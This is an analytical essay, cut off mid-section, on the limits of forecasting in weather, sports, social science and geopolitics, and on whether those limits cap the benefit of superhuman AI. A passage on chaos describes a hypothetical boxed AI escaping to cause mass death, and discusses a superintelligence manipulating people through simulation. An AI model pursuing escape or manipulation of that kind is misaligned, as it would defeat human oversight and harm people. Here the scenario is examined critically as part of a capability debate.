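# Limits of forecasting across domains and what they imply about returns to greater intelligence

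## Forecast skill, predictability horizons and the question they raise

A forecast is a statement about a future state of the world, usually with a probability or a margin of error. People forecast storms, hospital admissions, election results, prices, wars and coups. In each case, forecasts become less accurate the further ahead the event is, until they are no better than a guess from past averages. More computing power, more data and better models push that point further into the future, much faster in some fields than in others.

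These limits now figure in a debate about artificial intelligence. If no one can forecast the weather on a given day two months ahead, or the wars of the next decade, an intelligence far above the human level might gain less from its extra ability than many people expect. This argument is hard to judge because "forecasting has hit a limit" can mean several things. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing those meanings comes from meteorologists, who have argued about how to score forecasts since the nineteenth century.

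### Skill and the reference forecast

Whether it is impressive to forecast tomorrow's rain correctly 83% of the time depends on the climate. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a panel linked to the World Meteorological Organization, gives the example of an invented year in which it rained on 105 of 365 days and a forecaster was right on 304 days, or 83%. Forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 days, or 71%.

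Forecast skill is the amount by which a forecast beats a simple reference of this sort. The usual references are random chance, the long-run average (meteorologists call it climatology) and "no change" from the latest observation. A skill score expresses the gain as a fraction of the largest gain possible, so 0 means no improvement on the reference and 1 means a perfect forecast. The forecaster in the example has a skill score of 0.61 against random guesses with the same mix of yes and no, but only 0.42 against the person who always says "no rain". Skill scores from different fields are therefore comparable only if their references are about equally hard to beat, which is often not the case.

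### The Brier score and its three parts

Many forecasts are probabilities, which are commonly scored with the Brier score. Brier (1950) introduced it at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its modern form, the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

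Brier illustrated his score with ten rain forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. The forecaster scored 0.095, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. These scores are 0.19 and 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The forecaster's skill over the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) is 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55.

The squaring has a purpose. If the real chance of rain is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score works out as

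(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only when f equals p. Forecasters therefore do best by stating their honest best estimate. Brier wanted this because he had seen forecasters under other scoring systems either ignore the score or hedge to improve it.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen at the stated rates, so that rain falls on 30% of the days with a stated chance of 30%. Calibration is only one part of the Brier score. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, showed in 1973 that the score splits exactly into three terms, which Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out as follows, with "miscalibration" here standing for what meteorologists call reliability:

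Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration and resolution are computed by grouping forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the rate at which the event occurred in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's rate and the overall base rate, so it measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Both averages weight each group by its share of the forecasts. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events.

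Three imaginary forecasters can show the terms at work. They face ten days, and it rains on three.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill over base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 60% on five days (three wet), 0% on five days (none wet) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| C | 80% and 20% on the same two sets of days | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

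Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, but anyone with an almanac could have made the same forecasts, and they are useless for choosing which day to carry an umbrella. Decker (2026) makes this complaint in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* about studies that judge betting markets by calibration alone. A sports market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated. A market that gave one team a 100% chance in each game and was wrong in 1% of games would be slightly less well calibrated, but its Brier score would be much better, at 0.01 rather than 0.25.

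Forecaster C sorts the days exactly as well as B does and could match B's score by taking 20 points off every forecast, a correction that requires only a track record. No such adjustment would help A, who needs information about the individual days. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) generalizes this correction by recalibrating the forecasts, scoring them again, and counting the improvement as miscalibration. It also repeats a maxim from the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues that forecasts should be as sharp (close to 0 or 1) as possible, subject to calibration.

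Sharp forecasts can still score badly if they are poorly calibrated. Siegert constructs an artificial case in which the true chance of an event is equally likely to be 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. The forecaster states the true chance every time, except that 55% becomes 100%. This error affects only a sixth of the cases, but it produces a miscalibration of 0.034 against a resolution of 0.029, so the forecaster scores worse than someone who says 30% every time, despite knowing a great deal.

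### Ignorance and irreducible error

The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who knows only the base rate, so it is not the limit of what anyone could achieve. In Siegert's artificial case, the base rate scores 0.210 and the overconfident forecaster about 0.215, while a forecaster who always stated the true chance would score 0.181. That last figure is the irreducible error, which remains after using everything knowable at the time of the forecast. The difference between 0.215 and 0.181 comes from the forecaster's own mistakes, and better judgment could remove the whole difference. In terms of skill, the forecaster is at −0.02 and the best attainable is 0.14. The gap between present skill and the best attainable skill is called the headroom.

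Siegert could calculate the headroom because the constructed example specified the true probabilities. In a real election or war, we observe a single outcome but not its true probability, so a bad score may reflect a poor forecaster or a hard question. Estimates of headroom for real events are therefore always indirect, which is one reason informed people disagree so widely about its size.

Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), stress that the distinction is not absolute and that a change of setting can turn one kind into the other. For example, the evening before a central bank's interest-rate decision, a trader can only estimate the odds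 of each outcome, while a committee member who has already counted the votes is close to certain of the result.

More data does not always reduce ignorance either, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows with an example. A hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off, and it affects outcomes only under a condition that never occurs in the available data. A forecaster could collect such data forever and learn nothing about the switch, yet a single observation under the missing condition would reveal its position. The paper concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends partly on the kinds of data someone can acquire.

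With fixed data, extra intelligence can improve a forecast only through better reasoning, which at most brings the stated probability f closer to p. A more intelligent forecaster may also think of new things to measure, which can move p itself towards 0 or 1 and lower the floor on expected error. So a claim that something is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies what the forecaster may observe.

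### Why the horizon moves slowly

The predictability horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast has no useful skill. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds. The practical horizon is the limit with present data, models and computing power, which the paper estimates at around ten days for day-to-day weather. The intrinsic horizon is the limit with a nearly perfect model and data, which it estimates at about two weeks.

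Part of the reason for such limits is chaos, the property of some systems that small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues (2001), in *Predictability*, give the standard derivation. Let d0 be the error in the measurement of the starting state and r the error-growth rate, also known as the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t the error is

d(t) = d0·exp(rt).

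The forecast stays useful until the error reaches D, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting d(T) equal to D and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = (1/r)·ln(D/d0).

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so the returns to better measurement diminish. If the error doubles every 1.5 days (r = ln 2/1.5, or about 0.46 per day), halving the initial error adds 1.5 days to the horizon, however accurate the measurements already were. Cutting the error tenfold adds about 5 days, and cutting it a hundredfold adds about 10. Adding a month would take twenty halvings, or about a millionfold reduction in the initial error.

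An error-doubling time of 1.5 days is realistic for weather models, though estimates vary. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports 1.5 to 2.3 days across a set of AI weather models. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) finds about one day for GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Some of that difference may come from how error was measured, since the GraphCast experiment tracked squared differences between forecasts, and a squared error doubles in half the time. Reducing the initial error extends the forecast further when errors grow more slowly. At a doubling time of three days, a tenfold reduction would add about ten days.

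The simulations by Zhang and colleagues offer a rough check on the formula. By their estimate, halving today's initial error would gain about two days and cutting it tenfold would gain three to five, which is close to the arithmetic above. Beyond that point the formula overestimates the gain. Zhang and colleagues expect further cuts to add perhaps hours or minutes, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large ones. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) notes that under ordinary chaos, by contrast, the horizon could in principle be extended indefinitely, though each extension would take an absurd amount of effort.

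The formula can also underestimate how far ahead we can forecast. Boffetta and colleagues describe an asteroid that moves chaotically between two much heavier planets. Once the calculation includes the asteroid's faint pull on the planets, all three bodies form a single chaotic system with one error-growth rate, and a naive use of the formula gives the planets a horizon as short as the asteroid's. Astronomers can forecast the planets for far longer than that, because the error in the asteroid's position stops growing when it is as large as the asteroid's range of motion, and from then on it affects the planets only as weak noise. In the review's simplified model, halving the coupling strength quadruples the horizon of the regular part, which corresponds to the planets.

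Elections, markets and wars have no agreed equations of motion in which to measure r, so the formula is at most an analogy there. By that analogy, each further stretch of lead time may take a multiple of the effort needed for the one before, but only a field's forecasting record can show whether it does.

### Three curves

People arguing about the limits of forecasting often confuse three relationships. The skill curve plots skill at a fixed lead time, say three days, against resources such as computing power, data and expert effort. The horizon curve plots the predictability horizon against those same resources. The benefit curve plots practical benefit against forecast skill. Saturation, the flattening of skill as resources grow, is a feature of the skill curve, but people often infer it from the horizon curve.

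The chaos formula shows how much these two can differ. The table uses a fixed doubling time of 1.5 days and gives each error as a fraction of the largest tolerable error.

| Initial error | Horizon | Error on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0 days | 16% |
| 0.5% | 11.5 days | 8% |
| 0.1% | 14.9 days | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 19.9 days | 0.16% |

From the top row to the bottom, the measurements improve a hundredfold. The horizon only doubles, but the error on day 6 also falls a hundredfold, so a user who plans six days ahead would see no diminishing returns. This comparison leaves out the resources each improvement requires. If those rise steeply enough, returns could diminish for both the horizon and the day 6 error.

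Skill scores can also make large gains look small, because they cannot exceed 1. If a forecast's mean squared error falls from 10% of the reference forecast's to 2.5%, its skill rises from 0.90 to 0.975. On a chart this looks like a plateau, although the squared error has fallen by three quarters. Whether that reduction matters depends on the consequences of the errors, which skill scores don't measure.

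The benefit curve is the least understood of the three. *What Is a Good Forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value, or how much it helps someone make a decision. The Joint Working Group illustrates the difference with a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps almost no one. It also describes a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. That forecast scores badly on most standard measures, but a forecaster writing a public warning may still find it very useful.

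Murphy also reported that the relation between forecast quality and value is inherently nonlinear, and that a better score can even accompany lower value when the score measures only one aspect of quality. Thresholds are one plausible source of nonlinearity, since a small gain in skill can be worth a great deal or nothing depending on whether it makes a forecast good enough to act on. A city that needs three days to evacuate gains little from a more accurate one-day storm forecast, but may gain enormously when the three-day forecast becomes just good enough to justify evacuating.

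The view that forecasting limits cap the value of superhuman intelligence is right only if the benefit curve flattens when the skill and horizon curves do. Some critics reply that the skill curve has not flattened yet, since present forecasters are well below the best attainable skill. Others expect the benefits to keep growing through short-range accuracy and through control, which means acting on a system, usually with repeated feedback, to steer it where the actor wants.

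## The view that forecasting limits cap the benefit of superhuman intelligence

Most writers who hold this view expect AI to become very capable, but they give different reasons why the limits of forecasting would hold it back. Some argue from physics that certain forecasts are impossible. Others argue from track records that people, or even simple formulas, already forecast about as well as anyone could.

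### Chaos and the pinball table

Some stories about superintelligent AI rely on extraordinary foresight. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, retells one in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with nanofactories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the story ridiculous because the outcome would at some point depend on a chaotic system that no intelligence could forecast.

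Heninger and Johnson (2023) make the general argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They imagine a superintelligence with as much memory and computing power as it likes, limited only by the laws of physics. It might still do little better than humans at some tasks, either because people already do them almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because they are so hard that even the superintelligence would do badly. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos puts many forecasts in the second group. Some error in the starting state always remains, because instruments have finite precision and heat and quantum effects add noise. Chaos then amplifies that error until the forecast is useless.

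Heninger uses pinball to show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a ball is heading almost straight at a round disk of radius R, and the forecaster's estimate of its path is off to one side by a small distance d. The ball hits the disk at a slightly different point from the one expected, where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of about d/R. A bounce doubles that angle, so the ball leaves in a direction that differs from the forecast by about 2d/R. After it has travelled a distance L to the next disk, the error in its position is roughly

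d + L·(2d/R) = d·(1 + 2L/R).

If L is about twice R, the error grows about fivefold with each bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to 2.4 centimetres, about the size of a disk. The forecaster then cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Measuring the ball's position more precisely extends the forecast very little. A forecaster who knew the position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict the ball's path for only three or four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would add only eight or nine bounces.

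Expert pinball players nevertheless score far more than beginners. They catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They seldom need to predict where the ball would be after a dozen bounces, because they rarely let it bounce that many times. AI Impacts accepts that a machine could outplay people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the board. The calculation therefore shows a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast a freely bouncing ball, but it doesn't establish a limit on a player's score.

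Chaos also does not always prevent long-range forecasts. The slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts doubts that errors in predicting it would grow noticeably in less than 100,000 years. If that is right, the chaos is irrelevant to any human plan. Heninger and Johnson also point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, although in some systems the statistics also drift chaotically.

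Heninger and Johnson care most about the human brain. AI Impacts reports that where neurons behave chaotically, errors typically grow in less than a second. If this affects behavior, a superintelligence could not simulate a particular person accurately enough to test thousands of messages and choose one certain to work. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that researchers have not settled how much of the chaos in neurons reaches behavior. Even if much of it does, the result would rule out only manipulation that requires an exact simulation. Advertisers and con artists manipulate people using rough knowledge of how people tend to react, and a superintelligence might have much better knowledge of this kind.

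### Long horizons and the skill they reward

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply a similar idea to companies and governments. They accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but they doubt that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals could defeat people who also have AI tools. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The all-AI firm would have a large advantage only if superhuman intelligence were very useful for long-term strategy.

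Barak and Edelman argue that the skill needed for a near-optimal forecast rises with the horizon and then falls. At first, forecasts further ahead are both less accurate and harder to make well. At five days, for example, a large weather model easily beats a rule of thumb. At some point, though, even the best forecaster can do no better than the rule of thumb, which almost anyone can apply. Barak and Edelman cite similar advice from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, who tells forecasters to skip the easiest and the most impenetrable questions and work on those in between. On their view, strategies with many branches of moves and countermoves work in chess but are much less useful in a world full of unpredictable people.

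Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from Sweden, where the army gave young men cognitive tests at enlistment. Researchers later matched the scores to the men's occupations. Barak and Edelman classify politicians and chief executives as making longer-range decisions, or decisions involving more people, than the professionals in the lower half of this table.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
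|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

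The leaders do score lower on average, although they earn more. But the chief executives' scores are evidence against the claim, because they rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, as do earnings. Running a larger firm presumably involves more people and longer plans, so by Barak and Edelman's reasoning the scores should fall. The heads of the largest firms score nearly the same as the lawyers and political scientists.

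Barak and Edelman add that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the doctors average only 1.2 standard deviations above it, and few people would conclude that intelligence hardly matters in medicine. The average score in a job reflects who gets the job, which depends on schooling, ambition and connections as well as ability, so it doesn't measure how much better a more intelligent person would do the work. Similarly, AI Impacts replies to the essay that if chief executives also need charisma, for example, and firms must accept less intelligence to get it, the average score would be lower even if intelligence were very valuable at every level. The Swedish data also don't measure the value of abilities far beyond the human range.

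AI Impacts would also amend the theory. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system, and knowing when to use them, can be very difficult, so the best attainable result may not take less skill at long range, even though each extra bit of intelligence brings less benefit. This weaker claim about diminishing benefit seems right to me for passive forecasting, and it fits the logarithmic horizon of chaotic systems, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining benefit is. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could effectively compete with a superintelligence.

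The line between short-term and long-term work is also hard to draw. Barak and Edelman classify a scientific paper as a short-term product because others can judge it on its merits. One reader objected that no one knew whether Richard Hamilton's long program for proving the Poincaré conjecture would succeed until Grigori Perelman completed it. Long-term success can also come from a series of short-term successes. A firm that designs better products every year accumulates money and expertise, even if its managers can't forecast the market a decade ahead.

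### The prediction that AI will not outforecast trained people

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human limitations matter greatly in relatively few real-world tasks. Machines far outplay people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, which most work does not require. In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the irreducible error to be high and human performance to be close to the limit already. Forecasting tournaments can test this prediction.

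They give two examples, forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and especially if they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The prediction combines two claims, that most of the error in trained people's forecasts is irreducible and that AI can't do much better than they do. The first can be true without the second. If trained people have a Brier score of 0.20 on a set of questions and the lowest attainable score is 0.15, most of their error is irreducible, but an AI's score could still be a quarter lower. Narayanan and Kapoor support both claims with general reasoning about human abilities and don't estimate the irreducible error in geopolitics.

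They also say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human flaws such as poor calibration. If an AI beat a team of people only because the team was consistently overconfident, a simple statistical correction to the team's forecasts might remove the AI's lead, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say the lead was not meaningful. A lead in resolution, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, would be much harder for them to dismiss.

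They restated their broader thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) and plan a book for 2027, but do not appear to have revised the forecasting prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who disagrees with them on most things, called the prediction a great test case in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) and expected a decisive answer within two years. By November, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on traditional questions. A tie is compatible with the prediction, but a clear and lasting lead over well-equipped human teams would refute it.

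### How much prediction markets add to simple models

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim would be more convincing if very different forecasting methods all reached about the same accuracy. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, found something like this in sports and films. They studied prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event and the price serves as a forecast. Earlier research had mostly asked whether markets beat other methods, so Goel and colleagues asked by how much. In a blog post with the same title, Goel (2010) compared the usual interest in rankings to the fame of Usain Bolt, who won the 2008 Olympic 100 metres but finished only 340 milliseconds ahead of the runner in eighth place.

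For American football, the researchers used more than 7,000 games. Their baseline gave the home team a 58% chance every time, whoever was playing. Their simple model added only the two teams' recent records:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (A − B)/2,

where A and B are the shares of their last 16 games that the home team and the visitors had won. If the home team had won 12 of them and the visitors 8, the model would give the home team a 70.5% chance. It ignores injuries, weather, tactics and everything else that football experts discuss. The researchers compared it with the Las Vegas betting market, a smaller online market, an online contest with cash prizes, and a poll of internet workers who earned three cents per prediction whether they were right or wrong.

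The film test compared a simple model with the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a popular play-money market, on the opening-weekend revenue of 97 releases. The model used the number of screens showing each film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opened. The baseline assumed that every film would earn the average, $8.1 million.

The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error), in points of winning margin for football and on a logarithmic scale for films. The last two rows are simple calculations from those errors.

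| | Football | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.5 | 1.90 |
| Simple model | 13.7 | 0.69 |
| Market | 13.3 | 0.65 |
| Market's error compared with the simple model's | 3% lower | 6% lower |
| Market's share of the total improvement on the baseline | 33% | 3% |

The cash-prize contest came within 0.1 points of the football market. Goel and colleagues also had data on 19,633 baseball games. Statistical analysis is almost a profession in baseball, yet the market and the simple model performed equally well to two decimal places. The researchers concluded that two or three pieces of information captured nearly all the predictive power in these fields. They also cite earlier comparisons of business and economic forecasts in which simple methods did almost as well as the most sophisticated ones.

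Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, returned to it sixteen years later in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He now thinks most questions people care about are roughly as hard as forecasting next month's weather, and he expects AI to become slightly superhuman at forecasting but no more. In a footnote, he limits this to the next couple of years and allows that an actual superintelligence might be different.

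Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports are a poor guide because people design them to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, he argued, because no one would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by repeating the football comparison using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, 37% of the total. The baseline's error rose to 15.1 points, but the Las Vegas market's error of 13.2 was still only slightly better than the simple model's 13.5. Alexander remains unconvinced, and even these mismatched teams play in a league that tries to keep its teams close.

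Alexander also argues that the size of the gain depends on the comparison. In football, knowing which teams were playing and how good they were cut the error by 0.8 points, and using the market's forecast cut it by another 0.4. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.) The market's further gain was half as large as the gain from knowing the most obvious facts about the game, which sounds much more impressive than 3%.

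That is a fair reading of the football result, but the film result suggests the opposite. The market's 6% advantage over the simple model for films looks larger than its advantage in football, yet it supplied only about 3% of the total improvement on the baseline. The simple model was typically off by a factor of about 2.0, and the market reduced this to about 1.9. Alexander's defense is that the simple film model already accounts for whether a film is a blockbuster and how many people are interested in it, which leaves the market little to add. I think this is true, but it largely concedes the original point that a few easily obtained facts account for most of the improvement.

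Alexander also considers geopolitics. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.13 on the Brier score, while the football markets beat it by only 0.04. Alexander concludes that much more can be predicted about world events than about sports. However, part of the difference may arise because a constant 50% forecast is easier to beat on world events. If only 10% of the questions in a tournament came true, someone who said 10% every time would score 0.09, beating the 50% forecast by 0.16 without knowing anything about any particular question. Home teams win 58% of football games, so forecasting a 58% chance of a home win every time gains almost nothing.

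Neither side's percentages measure how much forecasts could still improve, because the study only compared existing methods with one another. Correcting for the particular teams involved did not improve on the football market, which suggests that the market had already absorbed that information. This result provides little evidence about information that no bettor had, such as an injury that a team had kept secret. The study is good evidence that the methods of its time had saturated in fields where the relevant facts were few and public. Alexander had an AI coding tool repeat the sports analysis on today's much larger markets. The tool reported almost the same result, but Alexander could not follow its reasoning and does not vouch for it.

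### From a limit on forecasts to a limit on achievement

Even if all these limits are real, they cap what intelligence can achieve only if success depends on forecasting things at ranges where they are unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson come close to stating this premise when they write that intelligence becomes much less useful without better predictions to plan on. Barak and Edelman apply it to business and political strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor make a slightly different argument. They expect people with AI tools to stay close to the best attainable performance in many important areas, which would leave a more autonomous AI little advantage.

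Reeves accepts that forecasting has limits but disagrees that they cap the benefit of superhuman intelligence. Reeves expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things", with forecasting as an exception, and compares the opposing argument to dismissing superintelligence because it could not beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. Reeves sees chess, mathematics and programming as early examples of what will happen in other fields, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as unusual.

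The premise is most plausible for long plans that must be fixed in advance. If each step has a 90% chance of working and the steps are independent, a plan with ten steps succeeds 35% of the time and one with twenty steps only 12%. If nothing can reduce the 10% risk at each step, a more intelligent planner who must keep to the same steps faces the same odds. The story of the AI that escapes by changing someone's tone of voice requires a plan of this sort, so the objection to it is strong.

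But a more intelligent planner might find a plan with fewer steps, or wait to see how each step turns out before choosing the next. AI Impacts gives the example that people cannot forecast the weather far ahead but can partly influence it by seeding clouds, if they adjust their actions daily. Poor forecasts are therefore much weaker evidence of poor results when a planner can observe and correct than when it must commit everything to a single distant outcome.

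## The view that present forecasters are well below the limit

Some writers think forecasters have had too little data, time and money for their record to reveal much about the best attainable skill. Scott Alexander pointed out in July 2026, on Astral Codex Ten, that a forecast from a team of top professionals can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions buy one, for a few very important questions. Alexander then paid $8 for an AI forecaster to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes, it estimated 7% and cited 212 sources. Careful forecasts have only just become this cheap, so it is too early to know how much the extra effort can improve accuracy.

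### Why a plateau does not reveal irreducible error

For any fixed set of data, there is a limit to how much any method can improve on the base rate. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, builds on earlier climate research to state it exactly. The result uses the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters according to how little probability they gave to what happened:

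largest possible gain = H(outcome) − H(outcome given the data).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

In the earlier example, three of ten days are rainy. A forecaster who knows only the base rate faces 0.881 bits of uncertainty per day. One who can separate five certainly dry days from five days with a 60% chance of rain faces 0.485 bits. The difference, 0.396 bits, is the most that anyone can gain from that information, however intelligent they are. But if a new satellite could show which of the five doubtful days would be wet, the largest possible gain would rise to the full 0.881 bits.

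Accuracy can therefore stop improving either because forecasters have extracted all the predictive information in their data or because their models are all missing the same thing. Even in the first case, they have reached the limit only for that data.

Catt also shows that predictability need not decline steadily as forecasts reach further ahead. In one constructed monthly series with a strong yearly pattern, a forecaster who sees only the latest value can gain 0.14 units one month ahead, almost nothing six months ahead and 0.49 units twelve months ahead. Someone who stopped testing at six months would badly underestimate how far ahead the series can be predicted.

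Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that no one can know when forecasters have reached the limit. Forecasts can improve through a better model, better measurement of the predictors or better measurement of the outcome itself. The remaining error is irreducible only when none of these can improve, and researchers have no way to confirm that. This is a good reason not to infer a hard limit when accuracy stops improving. But it is no better evidence that forecasters have much room to improve, since an unknown limit could be just above present skill.

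### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists have run an unusually thorough test of what many methods can extract from the same data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) used a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. Its 112 authors included Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote the prediction that AI would not forecast better than trained people.

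The organizers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. The teams also received outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the others. The six outcomes were the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had job training.

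Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. Predicting the average for everyone scores about 0, and perfect predictions score 1. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries.

Combining the entries barely helped, because they were so similar. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Agreement among forecasters is therefore weak evidence that they are near the limit. When Alexander asked a second AI forecaster and a human superforecaster the question about colds, they answered 8.8% and 5–10%, close to the first AI's 7%, but all three could be missing the same important fact.

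For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They focused on children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. The table gives three examples, with grades on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the model lacked |
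|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that school term studying in the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbor and several relatives had given her family a great deal of help |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than the survey's lowest option, "not very close" |

Lundberg and colleagues call all these errors irreducible, meaning that no method could remove them using the recorded variables. But some were reducible given everything knowable at the time. A better survey could have recorded Lola's helpers and Hennessey's home life by age nine. More recent data could have revealed where Charles was studying. But another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly, and perhaps no one could have foreseen his death when she was nine.

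So the score of 0.2 is not a limit on how predictable children's grades are, but the interviews give little reason to expect a large and easy improvement. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because different facts mattered for different children.

Adding more variables also makes it harder to learn how each one relates to the outcome. A model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters, and the teams had outcomes for only 2,121 families. A superhuman intelligence would face the same shortage of data unless it already knew a great deal about how lives unfold. Yan and Rahal are more hopeful and point to government records and children's essays as richer sources of data, though Lundberg and colleagues regard the value of government records as an open question.

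### Estimating a limit by simulation

Researchers can't rerun a child's life, but they can run a simulation many times from the same starting point to measure its irreducible error directly. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) first tested how well they could predict the spread of real Twitter posts, then tried this approach with simulated ones.

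"Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" (2016) predicted how often other users would share each of 852 million tweets containing links from February 2015, using only information available before the tweet was posted. Facts about the content explained less than 5% of the variation. Adding facts about the user raised R² to 0.42, or 0.48 for a subset with more complete data. How widely people had shared the user's earlier tweets predicted sharing almost as well on its own as all the predictors together.

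This apparent saturation may not be the limit, because an earlier study of Twitter had reached a similar plateau at an R² of about 0.34. There too, other facts added little once the model included the user's past success. The later result suggests that 0.34 was not the limit, though the comparison is loose because the datasets differ.

Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users in which each person who received an item had a fixed chance of passing it on to each neighbor. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of contagiousness, or 8 billion in all. Results varied even among trials with the same starting user and contagiousness, and that variation gave the irreducible error in the simulation.

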